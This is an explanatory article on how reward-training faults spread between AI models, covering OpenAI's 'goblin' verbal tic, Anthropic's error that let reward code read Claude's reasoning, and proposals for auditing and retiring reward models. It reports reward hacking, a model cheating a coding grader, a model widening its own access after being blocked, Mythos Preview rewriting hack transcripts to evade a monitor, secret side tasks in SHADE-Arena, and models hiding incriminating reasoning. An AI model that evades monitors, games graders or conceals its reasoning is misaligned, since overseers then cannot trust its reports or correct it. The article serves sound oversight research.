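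Here $\bar r_{k,d}^{\,\text{with}}$ is the average score that reward signal $k$ gives to outputs in dataset $d$ that contain the words, and $\bar r_{k,d}^{\,\text{without}}$ is the average for outputs that don't, with the two groups matched by task. For example, if a personality signal gives explanations of password security an average of 0.72 when they mention goblins and 0.65 when they don't, the uplift is 0.07. If a correctness signal averages 0.90 for both groups, its uplift is zero, so it doesn't favor mentioning goblins.

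In OpenAI's audit, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately, with a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets. This figure doesn't measure the size of the uplift, and OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets it examined. The smallest number that could produce 76.2% is 21, with a positive uplift in 16. If the datasets were independent, a signal with no real preference would show a positive uplift in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3% of the time. If OpenAI had compared ten such signals, the chance of at least one doing so would be about one in eight. With several hundred datasets, luck would not be a plausible explanation for the 76.2%.

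The audit also cannot show whether the reward favoured the words themselves or the playful style that probably came with them. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with a neutral word, leave the rest of the answer unchanged and score it again. Whichever the reward favoured, the policy would learn to use the word, much as the policies in Hahm and colleagues' experiment learned an irrelevant keyword that happened to appear in better answers. But if the reward favoured playfulness in general, penalising "goblin" could lead the policy to another playful word.

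### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the audit did not explain why goblins also appeared without it. To find out, OpenAI tracked mentions of them during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

Equal relative increases can be very different in absolute terms. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 4% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it, both rates would quadruple, but the second increase would add only three mentions per 10,000 answers.

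OpenAI wrote that the evidence "suggests" the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. This is plausible because a policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after others. However, OpenAI inferred that one rate caused the other because the two rose together, and another part of training could have raised both. OpenAI does not report a direct test, which would involve repeating the run without the Nerdy reward and checking whether mentions without the Nerdy prompt still increased.

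The released models also do not show the same parallel rise. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions increased 40-fold in Nerdy but only 1.64-fold in Default. Ordinary uses of the word could account for some of the difference. For example, if 98 of every 100 mentions in Default came from conversations about games and folklore and the other two were stray metaphors, a 33-fold increase in the metaphors would produce the same 1.64-fold rise, from 100 total mentions to 164. Later stages of training may also have weakened the habit outside Nerdy. OpenAI has not explained the difference.

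*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment inspired by the incident. The researchers fine-tuned small open models on answers that always mentioned goblins, using the same system prompt for every example, then counted mentions under that prompt and under others. In some runs, they first trained the model on the goblin answers with no system prompt, then again with a persona prompt.

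| Training on goblin answers | Mentions with the persona prompt | Mentions with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

After persona training, a model with no earlier goblin training mentioned goblins almost only when using the persona. Using the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt gave a similar result, with the mention rate 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others. But in models that had already learned the habit without a system prompt, the rate outside the persona rose from 46.4% to 68.0% after persona training.

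These results make the simplest version of OpenAI's explanation less certain, because persona training alone did not spread the habit. They fit better with repeated rounds of training, in which the model already mentioned goblins sometimes in its ordinary style before the Nerdy reward strengthened the habit everywhere.

That experiment used imitation, whereas OpenAI's Nerdy reward worked through reinforcement learning. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding problems with a grader it could cheat, always under a prompt describing an expert programmer. The model then cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 41.8% to 54.7% under three others, including one with an instruction not to cheat. Behaviour learned through a reward can therefore spread widely to other prompts without earlier training on the same behaviour.

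The prompt may partly explain the contrast. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits generally spread further when the training prompt produced internal activations similar to those with no system prompt. A plain instruction to be helpful is closer to a model's ordinary behaviour than an unusual persona is.

The team also limited the spread by adding a KL penalty for changes in the model's answers when it had no system prompt. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it also did so in 39.4% of answers under other prompts. With the penalty, that share fell to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. A company might use a similar penalty to train one personality without changing the others, although the researchers tested it only on small models.

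### The feedback loop through fine-tuning data

According to OpenAI, the habit could also spread when the company reused a model's answers, which is one of the six routes by which a fault can pass between runs. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the highly rewarded answers mention goblins, so the model starts to mention them more often. If developers then use some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, that model or the next one learns to use the word by imitating them.

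Supervised fine-tuning makes all the words in an example more likely, whatever the reason for choosing it. If an answer explains photosynthesis clearly but calls chloroplasts "little green goblins", training on it for the explanation could also teach the model to use that phrase.

A small number of such examples could be enough to affect a later model. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 examples, and 200 of them mention goblins where 20 would be normal. A model that imitates the dataset closely will use the word ten times as often as it should. But a reviewer who reads 100 random examples has only an 18% chance of seeing even one that mentions goblins, and would probably not find it suspicious.

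OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search did not measure how much the words contributed to the model's behaviour, and "many" is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the dataset or how often the words normally appear.

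OpenAI also does not say whether these examples kept the Nerdy system prompt. If they did, the model could learn that goblins belong to that personality, but without the prompt it would learn them as part of its ordinary style. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the rate of mentions under other prompts was 0.4% when the training examples kept the prompt and 46.4% when they did not.

### Why GPT-5.5 still talked about goblins

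Goblins became less common in answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. This drop does not show that the model itself had become less likely to mention them. If former Nerdy users switched to other personalities and saw goblins at the average rate for those personalities, total mentions would fall by about 66% with no change to the model's weights.

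OpenAI also removed the Nerdy reward from training and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and removing a reward does not undo what a model has already learned from it. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had after OpenAI withdrew the personality.

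This is the strongest evidence that the habit had passed to a later model, since no GPT-5.5 user could have selected the Nerdy prompt, but it does not show how the habit passed. GPT-5.5 might have learned it from supervised fine-tuning data, been trained with the Nerdy reward before OpenAI removed that reward, or started from the weights of an earlier policy. OpenAI's two repairs address the first two possibilities, but filtering the data would not remove a habit from inherited weights.

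OpenAI employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The company added an instruction to the tool's developer prompt never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI also published a command that lets users who like the goblins remove the instruction.

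PC Gamer calls the instruction a "band aid solution" that leaves the root cause in place. This criticism is fair for GPT-5.5, because an instruction doesn't change a model's weights. But OpenAI also changed the reward and the data for future training, so the criticism is less fair to its response as a whole.

A strict word filter would remove good answers about real pigeons, while a looser one would have to judge whether each creature belongs. Either filter would also leave other parts of the style that the reward encouraged. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites experiments in which a student model picked up a teacher model's intentions even after researchers removed every example of the teacher acting on them. Those findings may not apply to a verbal tic, but they are a reason not to assume that filtering would keep a model from learning one. It is unclear whether creature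 words are still unusually common in later models such as GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI published a system card in September 2026.

### What is known about the reward itself

OpenAI consistently calls the source of the problem a "reward signal", which could have been a learned reward model or an AI judge with a written description of the Nerdy personality. Fixing a learned reward model might require new preference data, whereas fixing an AI judge might require only a change to its instructions.

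OpenAI also does not say whether it used the same reward to train GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If it did, and if each policy started from the previous one, the habit could have compounded as the bullet points did in the earlier calculation. But OpenAI may have revised the reward or increased its weight between models, and reused answers could have strengthened the habit even if the reward never changed. The evidence for reused outputs is firmer than the evidence for a reused reward, because OpenAI found the creature words in GPT-5.5's training data.

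The blog post *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* points out that OpenAI gives no confidence intervals and does not separate the effects of the prompt, the reward and the fine-tuning data. It adds that users may have imitated the model's language in their messages to it. OpenAI could estimate most of these effects by training models that are identical except for one missing component, though such runs would be expensive for a problem this minor.

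### Faults without a telltale word

The "goblin" fault was unusually easy to investigate because anyone can search for a single word, and this one looks out of place in a reply about software. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary from May 2026, argues that most unintended effects of a reward will be harder to see. They might change how often a model uses a tool, how it formats answers or how confident it sounds. The commentary concludes that rewards probably affect behaviour outside their intended setting much more often than the known incidents suggest. It offers no count to support this, and unnoticed faults are hard to count.

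OpenAI's paired comparison could help detect some less visible faults if an auditor sorted answers by length, number of headings or number of tool calls instead of by whether they contain a word. But someone first has to suspect the right feature. In the goblin case, that suspicion came from users' complaints and a safety researcher who happened to notice the word.

A later post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes a way to search for faults without specifying them in advance. AI judges look through past conversations for places where the user's mood worsens, assess whether ChatGPT caused it, and group the results into common themes. This could uncover unexpected faults if they annoy people, but it would have been less likely to catch the first mentions of goblins, which OpenAI's own staff found funny.

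## A reward code error shared by three Claude models

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its new model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an error that let reward code read the model's written reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts or answers. Anthropic disclosed the error in April 2026. It had also affected the training of the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI could trace the goblins by searching for a word, but this error left no such marker in the model's answers.

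Developers avoid scoring this reasoning because a model can learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of it while behaving just as badly, which makes the misbehaviour harder to detect.

### What the reward code could read

Anthropic trains Claude in many environments, each combining a set of tasks with the reward code that scores the results. The error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task) in three areas: operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases the model's reasoning also reached preference models, Anthropic's name for reward models trained on preferences.

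The 8% figure measures exposure, not influence. A program that checks only the final answer returns the same reward whatever the reasoning contains, but a preference model that receives the whole text may change its score based on the reasoning. Suppose a model can't find the figures for a spreadsheet and makes them up. A preference model that sees only the spreadsheet gives it 0.8. If it also sees the reasoning, it gives 0.3 when the model wrote there that the figures are invented and 0.8 when it did not. An honest report that the figures are missing gets 0.4. Inventing the figures already earned the highest reward before the error, but with the error the model also loses half a point for admitting the invention in its reasoning.

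Anthropic describes a single technical error in all three models, which implies that they shared environments or code. It withheld some details to protect its intellectual property, so it is unclear which component it reused.

### Reasoning inherited from older models

The report also describes an influence that repairing the reward code would not remove. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned by imitating transcripts from earlier Claude models, including their reasoning. Those models had learned similarly from older ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A habit of leaving things out could reach a new model this way even if nothing in the current run rewarded it.

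OpenAI's reuse of answers containing goblins worked the same way, but thoughts that an older model did not write down are much harder to search for in a dataset than goblins are.

Anthropic does not name the models at the start of the chain, but one candidate is Claude Opus 4. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says in its critique *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic exposed Opus 4's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to scoring, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid doing so. Anthropic later said that work on a pilot risk report had supported changes to training meant to make its models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Such changes do not alter old transcripts.

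The *Alignment Risk Update* also mentions two smaller influences. Anthropic filtered some of the fine-tuning examples with tools that could read the reasoning, so the reasoning affected which examples the model imitated. Mythos Preview also sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in its answers to users, where the reward is supposed to apply. Training could make that text more presentable, and the private reasoning too. Redwood Research guesses that this kind of spillover has done more than the coding errors to make Claude's reasoning less revealing.

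### What Anthropic's checks looked for

Before training begins, Anthropic checks its environments for reward hacks, which are ways to earn a high score without properly doing the task, and for prompts with instructions that don't match what is rewarded. Anthropic found and fixed many faults this way, but it has not measured how many it misses. It knows that some problematic environments got through because the model behaved badly in them during training. A separate check for environments that might reward power-seeking found nothing of concern.

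During training, a monitoring system examines the episodes themselves. It found some reward hacking of a kind familiar from earlier runs, and cases in which the model tried to widen its own access after something blocked it. To see how much the monitor would miss, Anthropic ran a key part of it on a set of realistic reward hacks. It detected about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. The failures included the following:

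- The model completed only the part of a task that would be graded.
- The model stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it.
- The model tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, and the monitor classed this as inefficiency.
- The prompt had described the hack as permissible. Anthropic sometimes does this deliberately, so that a model which learns a hack is less likely to start misbehaving elsewhere.

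Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of detected hacks so that the monitor would miss them. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by between 1% and 60%, but every hack still met the threshold for severe. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because the company does not train its models against the monitor.

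These tests are fairly demanding, but they examine the model's behavior, whereas the error involved the reward code's input. An episode can look exactly the same whether or not the reward code receives the model's reasoning, so even a monitor that caught every reward hack could have missed the error. Anthropic's description of its environment checks does not mention any test of the reward code's input.

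### Would 100 samples have found it?

Redwood Research argues that a simple audit would probably have found the error, provided the reader knew the reasoning was not supposed to be there. The audit would have involved reading 100 random samples of the exact text that went into the reward code or reward model.

If a share $p$ of the inputs is faulty and a reviewer recognises a faulty input with probability $q$, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ random samples is:

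$$P = 1-(1-pq)^n$$

With $p$ at 8%, $q$ at 1 and $n$ at 100, the chance is above 99.9%. It is still 98% if the reviewer recognises only half of the faulty inputs. If nobody has told the reviewer what to look for, $q$ may be close to zero and the number of samples hardly matters.

The result also depends on what share of episodes the error affects. Redwood points out that Opus 4.6 had an earlier, separate error of the same kind, which affected less than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. At that rate, a sample of 100 episodes has at most about a 1% chance of including an affected one.

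Anthropic has since revised its figures. The commentator thezvi quotes new estimates from the company's August 2026 risk report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. These estimates cover several later models but omit Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the formula's results for them, assuming that the reviewer recognises every faulty input.

| Case | Share of episodes | Chance of finding one in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
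|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April estimate | 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| Mythos Preview, August estimate | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | 213 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | About 1,100 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% | About 1,500 |
| Earlier error in Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | At least 30,000 |

The August estimates count episodes that Anthropic actually trained on, which may be why the figure for Mythos Preview is lower than in April. thezvi describes these estimates as lower bounds.

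Redwood's claim therefore holds for Mythos Preview on either estimate. It is weaker for Opus 4.6, where an audit would have been most valuable because it could have protected later models. Redwood thought a few hours of work should have been enough to notice the problem at that stage, but on the August figure, someone reading 100 samples would have had about an 80% chance of missing it.

Redwood wrote before those estimates appeared, and there is a better method than purely random sampling. Because the fault lay in particular environments, an auditor could read one input from each environment. Suppose a company has 1,000 environments, and 20 small ones with the fault supply 0.2% of the episodes. If the fault appears in every episode from those 20, reading one input per environment finds all 20. Reading 1,000 inputs at random has an 86% chance of finding at least one faulty input, but finds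 only two on average. Redwood also suggests concentrating some audits on influential parts of training, such as the end.

It also proposes a test that needs no human reader. Engineers take a finished episode, change only the reasoning and score it again:

$$\Delta = R(x,c,y) - R(x,c',y)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is the model's actions and answers, $c$ is the original reasoning, $c'$ is the altered version and $R$ is the reward. If the reward code ignores the reasoning, $\Delta$ is zero, apart from any random variation in an AI judge's scores. A computer can repeat this comparison for 30,000 episodes, which makes even a very rare fault detectable. However, a test that used only paraphrases as $c'$ could pass a faulty environment, because a preference model might give the same score to a light paraphrase but a much lower one to an added confession of cheating.

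Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It admits it is speculating wildly about what happened inside Anthropic, but guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for ensuring that all of them hid the reasoning. That would be a familiar problem with shared components, and easy to fix compared with training a model again.

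### How much the error mattered

Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview's misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". In April it did not know whether the error had significantly changed the model's reasoning. Its assessment did not depend on that reasoning and drew more on how the model had behaved in tests and in pilot use inside the company. Anthropic said it had little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its thinking.

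Two of the tests are relevant to the error. In the first, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This is good evidence that the model was not hiding useful information in its choice of words, but it can't show whether the model was leaving thoughts out. The second, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On attempts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than those models, so the rise could have happened without the error.

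Redwood largely accepts that the immediate danger was small. It notes that Anthropic relied little on written reasoning in its safety case, says the errors may not be representative of the company's safety work, and credits it with disclosing them. But it objects to the process, arguing that a company that cannot reliably keep the reasoning away from its reward code may also fail to keep safety tests out of training, and so trust the results of those tests too much. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* acknowledges errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and accepts that the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable models.

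Redwood also worries that new models could pick up some of the same reticence if Anthropic starts their training with reasoning from the affected models. Mythos Preview would then become another link in the chain of transcripts that Anthropic described.

### Later models

In June, two months after the April disclosure, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reported that technical errors had again exposed the reasoning to scoring in "a small fraction of episodes". The August risk report put that fraction at 2.7%. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic says it had believed it had removed almost all sources of leakage, but then discovered more. It appears to have fixed each source as it found it, but not yet to have had a reliable way to prevent new ones.

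A news report on Webull says that new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%. An auditor would need to read about 3,000 random inputs and find no faults to be 95% confident that this target had been met.

Anthropic responded more strongly to a different fault in Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had written training examples in which the model misbehaves and then admits it, intending the model to learn only from the admission. A bug made the model learn from the misbehaviour as well. According to passages reproduced by thezvi, Anthropic fixed the bug, found that the behaviour had largely corrected itself, and still restarted training from a point before the faulty data. A company can do this when it discovers a fault during the run. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were already in use by the time Anthropic disclosed the reward code error.

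OpenAI has made the same kind of mistake. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists GPT-5.4 Thinking, two smaller "mini" models and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 among the affected models. A new automated system found the errors, which supports Redwood Research's view that software can do much of this auditing. OpenAI saw no clear loss in its ability to monitor the models' reasoning but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It showed a draft to outsiders, and Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI changed the draft to address the most important criticisms.

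Earlier OpenAI work showed that grading a model's reasoning can lead the model to omit incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. The evidence of this effect in Claude is mixed. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed that the leakage had substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview's reasoning, as the SHADE-Arena results reflected, although it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. Mythos 5, which had a smaller share of exposed episodes, did worse than Mythos Preview on the same test. This would be expected if exposure teaches concealment, but the comparison is weak evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

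The next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, is among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The card's summary does not connect the result with reward code, and greater general ability could also explain it.

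By then, Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did so because of recent cybersecurity incidents, not the exposed reasoning.

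## Proposals for recording, auditing and retiring reward models

After Anthropic fixed its reward code, it found more places where the code could read Claude's reasoning. A lab can repair every affected environment or model only if it knows which ones they are. Researchers have proposed records, audits and withdrawal procedures that could help, although most were designed for datasets or for machine-learning systems in general.

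### Reward Reports and datasheets

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers keep updating for as long as a system is in use. Its six sections cover basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people affected, the implementation, the evaluation and the maintenance plan. If a reward combines several terms, the developers explain how they set the weights. They also record how often they retrain each part, whether they filter or discard data, and what would trigger a new report, such as a safety metric crossing a threshold.

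The maintenance section includes a changelog, in which developers date and explain each update. Gilbert and colleagues see this as the main difference from other documentation, which describes a model or dataset at one moment. A changelog for GPT-4o would have listed the user-ratings signal added in April 2025 and the weight of each reward signal before and after the change. This would not have shown that sycophancy would follow, but it would have given reviewers a reason to ask what behavior the older signals had been preventing.

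Gilbert and colleagues wrote an example Reward Report on BlenderBot 3, a 2022 Meta chatbot meant to improve through user feedback. They raise practical questions, such as how often Meta would retrain the model and which outputs would make the company take it offline. But a Reward Report covers a whole system, and the template has no field for the identifier of each reward checkpoint or for the later models trained with it.

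*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes documenting datasets the way the electronics industry documents components, with a sheet describing each one's characteristics and recommended uses. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and who will maintain it. Several questions suit preference data well, including who did the work and how they were paid, which errors are known, which tasks the data should not be used for, and how users will learn that a version is obsolete.

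A datasheet for UltraFeedback could have warned developers not to test their models on TruthfulQA, but it would not have revealed the scoring bug unless somebody had already found it. Gebru and colleagues say datasheets are not intended for tracking versions or provenance. They want datasheets written by hand, partly to make creators think about their data, and they accept that data that changes very often needs a different approach. A lab that adds comparisons every week would need an automatic log of the batches as well as a datasheet.

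### The ML Test Score

Breck, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *The ML Test Score*, set out 28 tests for machine-learning systems at Google, with seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals:

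$$S = \min(S_{\text{data}},\, S_{\text{model}},\, S_{\text{infrastructure}},\, S_{\text{monitoring}})$$

A team with 5 points in three groups and 1 point in monitoring scores 1 overall, which Breck and colleagues say may indicate serious holes in reliability.

The tests were written for systems such as ad prediction, but several would also apply to reward training. The second column below adapts them for that use and is not part of the original list.

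| Original test | Equivalent for a reward component |
|---|---|
| Teams hear about changes in anything they depend on | Everyone who uses a reward model's scores registers with its owner |
| A written schema states what the data should look like | The reward code rejects any input that contains the model's private reasoning |
| Someone reviews every model specification and stores it | Reward weights and scoring scripts go through review and get version numbers |
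| Training is reproducible | Engineers can retrain a reward model without a suspect batch and compare the two |
| Teams can return quickly to an earlier model | The lab keeps a policy checkpoint from before each new reward component |

The schema test is the most promising proposal for catching an error like Anthropic's. A program could check every input for reasoning, so detection would not depend on a reviewer happening to sample one of the rare faulty episodes. The test would work only if the reasoning carried a reliable marker and every environment used the check.

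Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no test was used by more than 80% of them. One team discovered an untested thousand-line file that created all its model's inputs. Several teams assumed the larger team supplying their data would notice any problem with it, even though the two teams might need different things from the data. The interviews are old and come from one company, but Redwood Research suspected a similar gap in responsibility at Anthropic nine years later.

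### Checking a reward model against its data

Good records identify a reward model's training data, but an audit is needed to find out what the model learned from it. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) audited two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant against 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The first model was trained on three other datasets and the second on those three plus HH-RLHF, so comparing them gives an idea of what HH-RLHF contributed.

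GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text in the dataset for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the targets, the qualities that the data was supposed to teach. The other 17, including eloquence and positive tone, were "spoilers" that a reward model might pick up by accident. Revel and colleagues then estimated how much each feature contributed to the score:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

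Here $r(t)$ is the score of text $t$, and $\alpha_i$ is a baseline for pair $i$ that absorbs the effect of the shared prompt. The term $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, called the feature imprint, is the number of points the feature adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

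The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first reward model to 2.09 in the second, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. By this measure the data largely had its intended effect, though the second model still rewarded eloquence to some extent.

The reward models' agreement with the human labels rose from 57% to 74%. Revel and colleagues call the other 26% "alignment resistance". The table divides the pairs by whether each reward model agreed with the human label. The last column shows how often GPT-4 Turbo agreed with that label in the pairs where it had a preference.

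| First reward model | Second reward model | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Agreed | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed | Agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% | 47% |

The 8% matters most for reuse because it shows that adding a dataset to an existing recipe can lose judgements that used to match people's. But many of these disagreements may not be errors in the reward model. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs, and human labellers often disagree with one another, so some of the 26% is probably noise in the labels.

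Revel and colleagues also used a language model to reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%, and its preference was more likely to switch when the rewording changed how positive an answer sounded.

The method requires reward models from both before and after the new data, so a lab that deletes old checkpoints can't use it. It also depends on GPT-4 Turbo's labels and on a list of features chosen in advance, so an auditor who didn't already know about ChatGPT's references to goblins would not have checked for them.

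### Newer audits, and the trouble with repairs

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose explanations for a reward model's choices, so an auditor no longer has to supply a list of possible explanations. The explainer reads two answers to the same prompt and suggests, in plain words, why one scored higher. Another step rewrites both answers, adding the suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring one and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. He, Wu and colleagues use the passes and failures to train the explainer further.

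This is a stricter test than OpenAI's comparison of outputs with and without "goblin", because it changes the answers instead of sorting existing ones, but it is far from reliable. Across three reward models, the best explainer's suggestions passed in both directions 41% to 48% of the time, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. The tool is also derived from earlier data and models, since He and colleagues trained it mainly on UltraFeedback and on explanations written by GPT-4o.

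Other recent audits start from known weaknesses. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that the confidence of three types of reward model fell systematically when an answer was reworded without changing its meaning. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured biases such as a preference for vague or jargon-filled answers and looked for their source in the training data. Fine-tuning on corrective examples reduced average miscalibration by only 6.9%. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the reward model's final scoring layer and reports that policies trained with the edited version were less wordy and less sycophantic.

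Results from trained policies are worth more than better benchmark scores, for a reason that Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrate. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against one of Skywork's reward models and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, set to 0, 4 or 8. The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the policy also began to express more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither of these side effects occurred when $\lambda$ was 0. Once longer answers no longer raised the score, the policy could still raise it by sounding certain.

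Lamparth and colleagues prove that an audit on a fixed set of answers can't always show whether repairing a reward model removed a bias, pushed the policy towards a different one, or overcorrected and made the answers worse. All three outcomes can give identical results on the fixed set, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers that a policy produces after optimising against the repaired reward. They surveyed 30 published repair methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to tell the outcomes apart.

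They recommend testing a repair with at least two policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. Best-of-$n$ sampling is enough for a first check, so a lab does not need a full training run each time.

### How withdrawn datasets stay in use

If a component is beyond repair, its owner has to withdraw it, but some public datasets have stayed in use after being withdrawn. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers connected with three datasets of faces and people. The creators of two of the datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had taken them down in 2019 after criticism over privacy. In a 20% sample of papers, Peng and colleagues found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in work published in 2020, including uses of versions that others had derived from them.

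Most of this use involved derivatives. Peng and colleagues also found 20 online code repositories that still offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Those models are the closest parallel to a policy trained against a withdrawn reward model, because they keep working without the original data.

Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, looked at six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or cut down. Only the creators of Tiny Images asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies. Three of the others disappeared from their websites without an explanation there. Luccioni and colleagues propose that anyone withdrawing a dataset publish a report with the following parts:

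- the reasons for the withdrawal and the risks involved
- a plan for ending access, with a list of the derived datasets affected
- a way to appeal
- a timeline
- rules for keeping a restricted copy, for example as evidence or for research
- a check by conferences that new papers do not use withdrawn data

They would also give each dataset a permanent identifier and keep all the reports in a central repository. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) adds that a repository can assign a new version number whenever a file changes. Under that rule, Skywork's contaminated dataset would have had a version number from the start. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes letting government agencies or industry groups publish lists of withdrawn benchmarks, because some developers have abandoned theirs and others may be unwilling to act.

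A list of faulty reward models would be useful for publicly released ones, but it might not change much by itself, since many software projects still refer to models that a security database has flagged as unsafe. Retiring a faulty reward model should be easier inside a lab, which controls the copies and can block a checkpoint from loading, though it is harder to find the models already trained with that checkpoint.

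### Tracing a fault through two generations

Suppose a company has a preference dataset, P, with 100,000 comparisons in ten equal batches. It trains reward model A on P and trains policy 1 against A. It then selects 40,000 of policy 1's answers as fine-tuning examples for policy 2, which is now its public assistant. It also pays labellers to compare another 30,000 pairs of policy 1's answers and trains reward model B on those comparisons. Next month it plans to train policy 3 against B.

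An engineer then discovers that the people who labelled the fourth batch of P had misread their instructions and chosen whichever answer sounded more certain. The fault could have travelled as follows:

$$P \rightarrow A \rightarrow \text{policy 1} \rightarrow \text{outputs} \rightarrow \{\text{policy 2},\; B\}$$

To find everything the fault could have reached, the company needs a record for each component that names its direct inputs:

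| Component | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| P | Version; batch, date and labelling instructions for each comparison |
| A | Checkpoint identifier; base model; version of P; training code |
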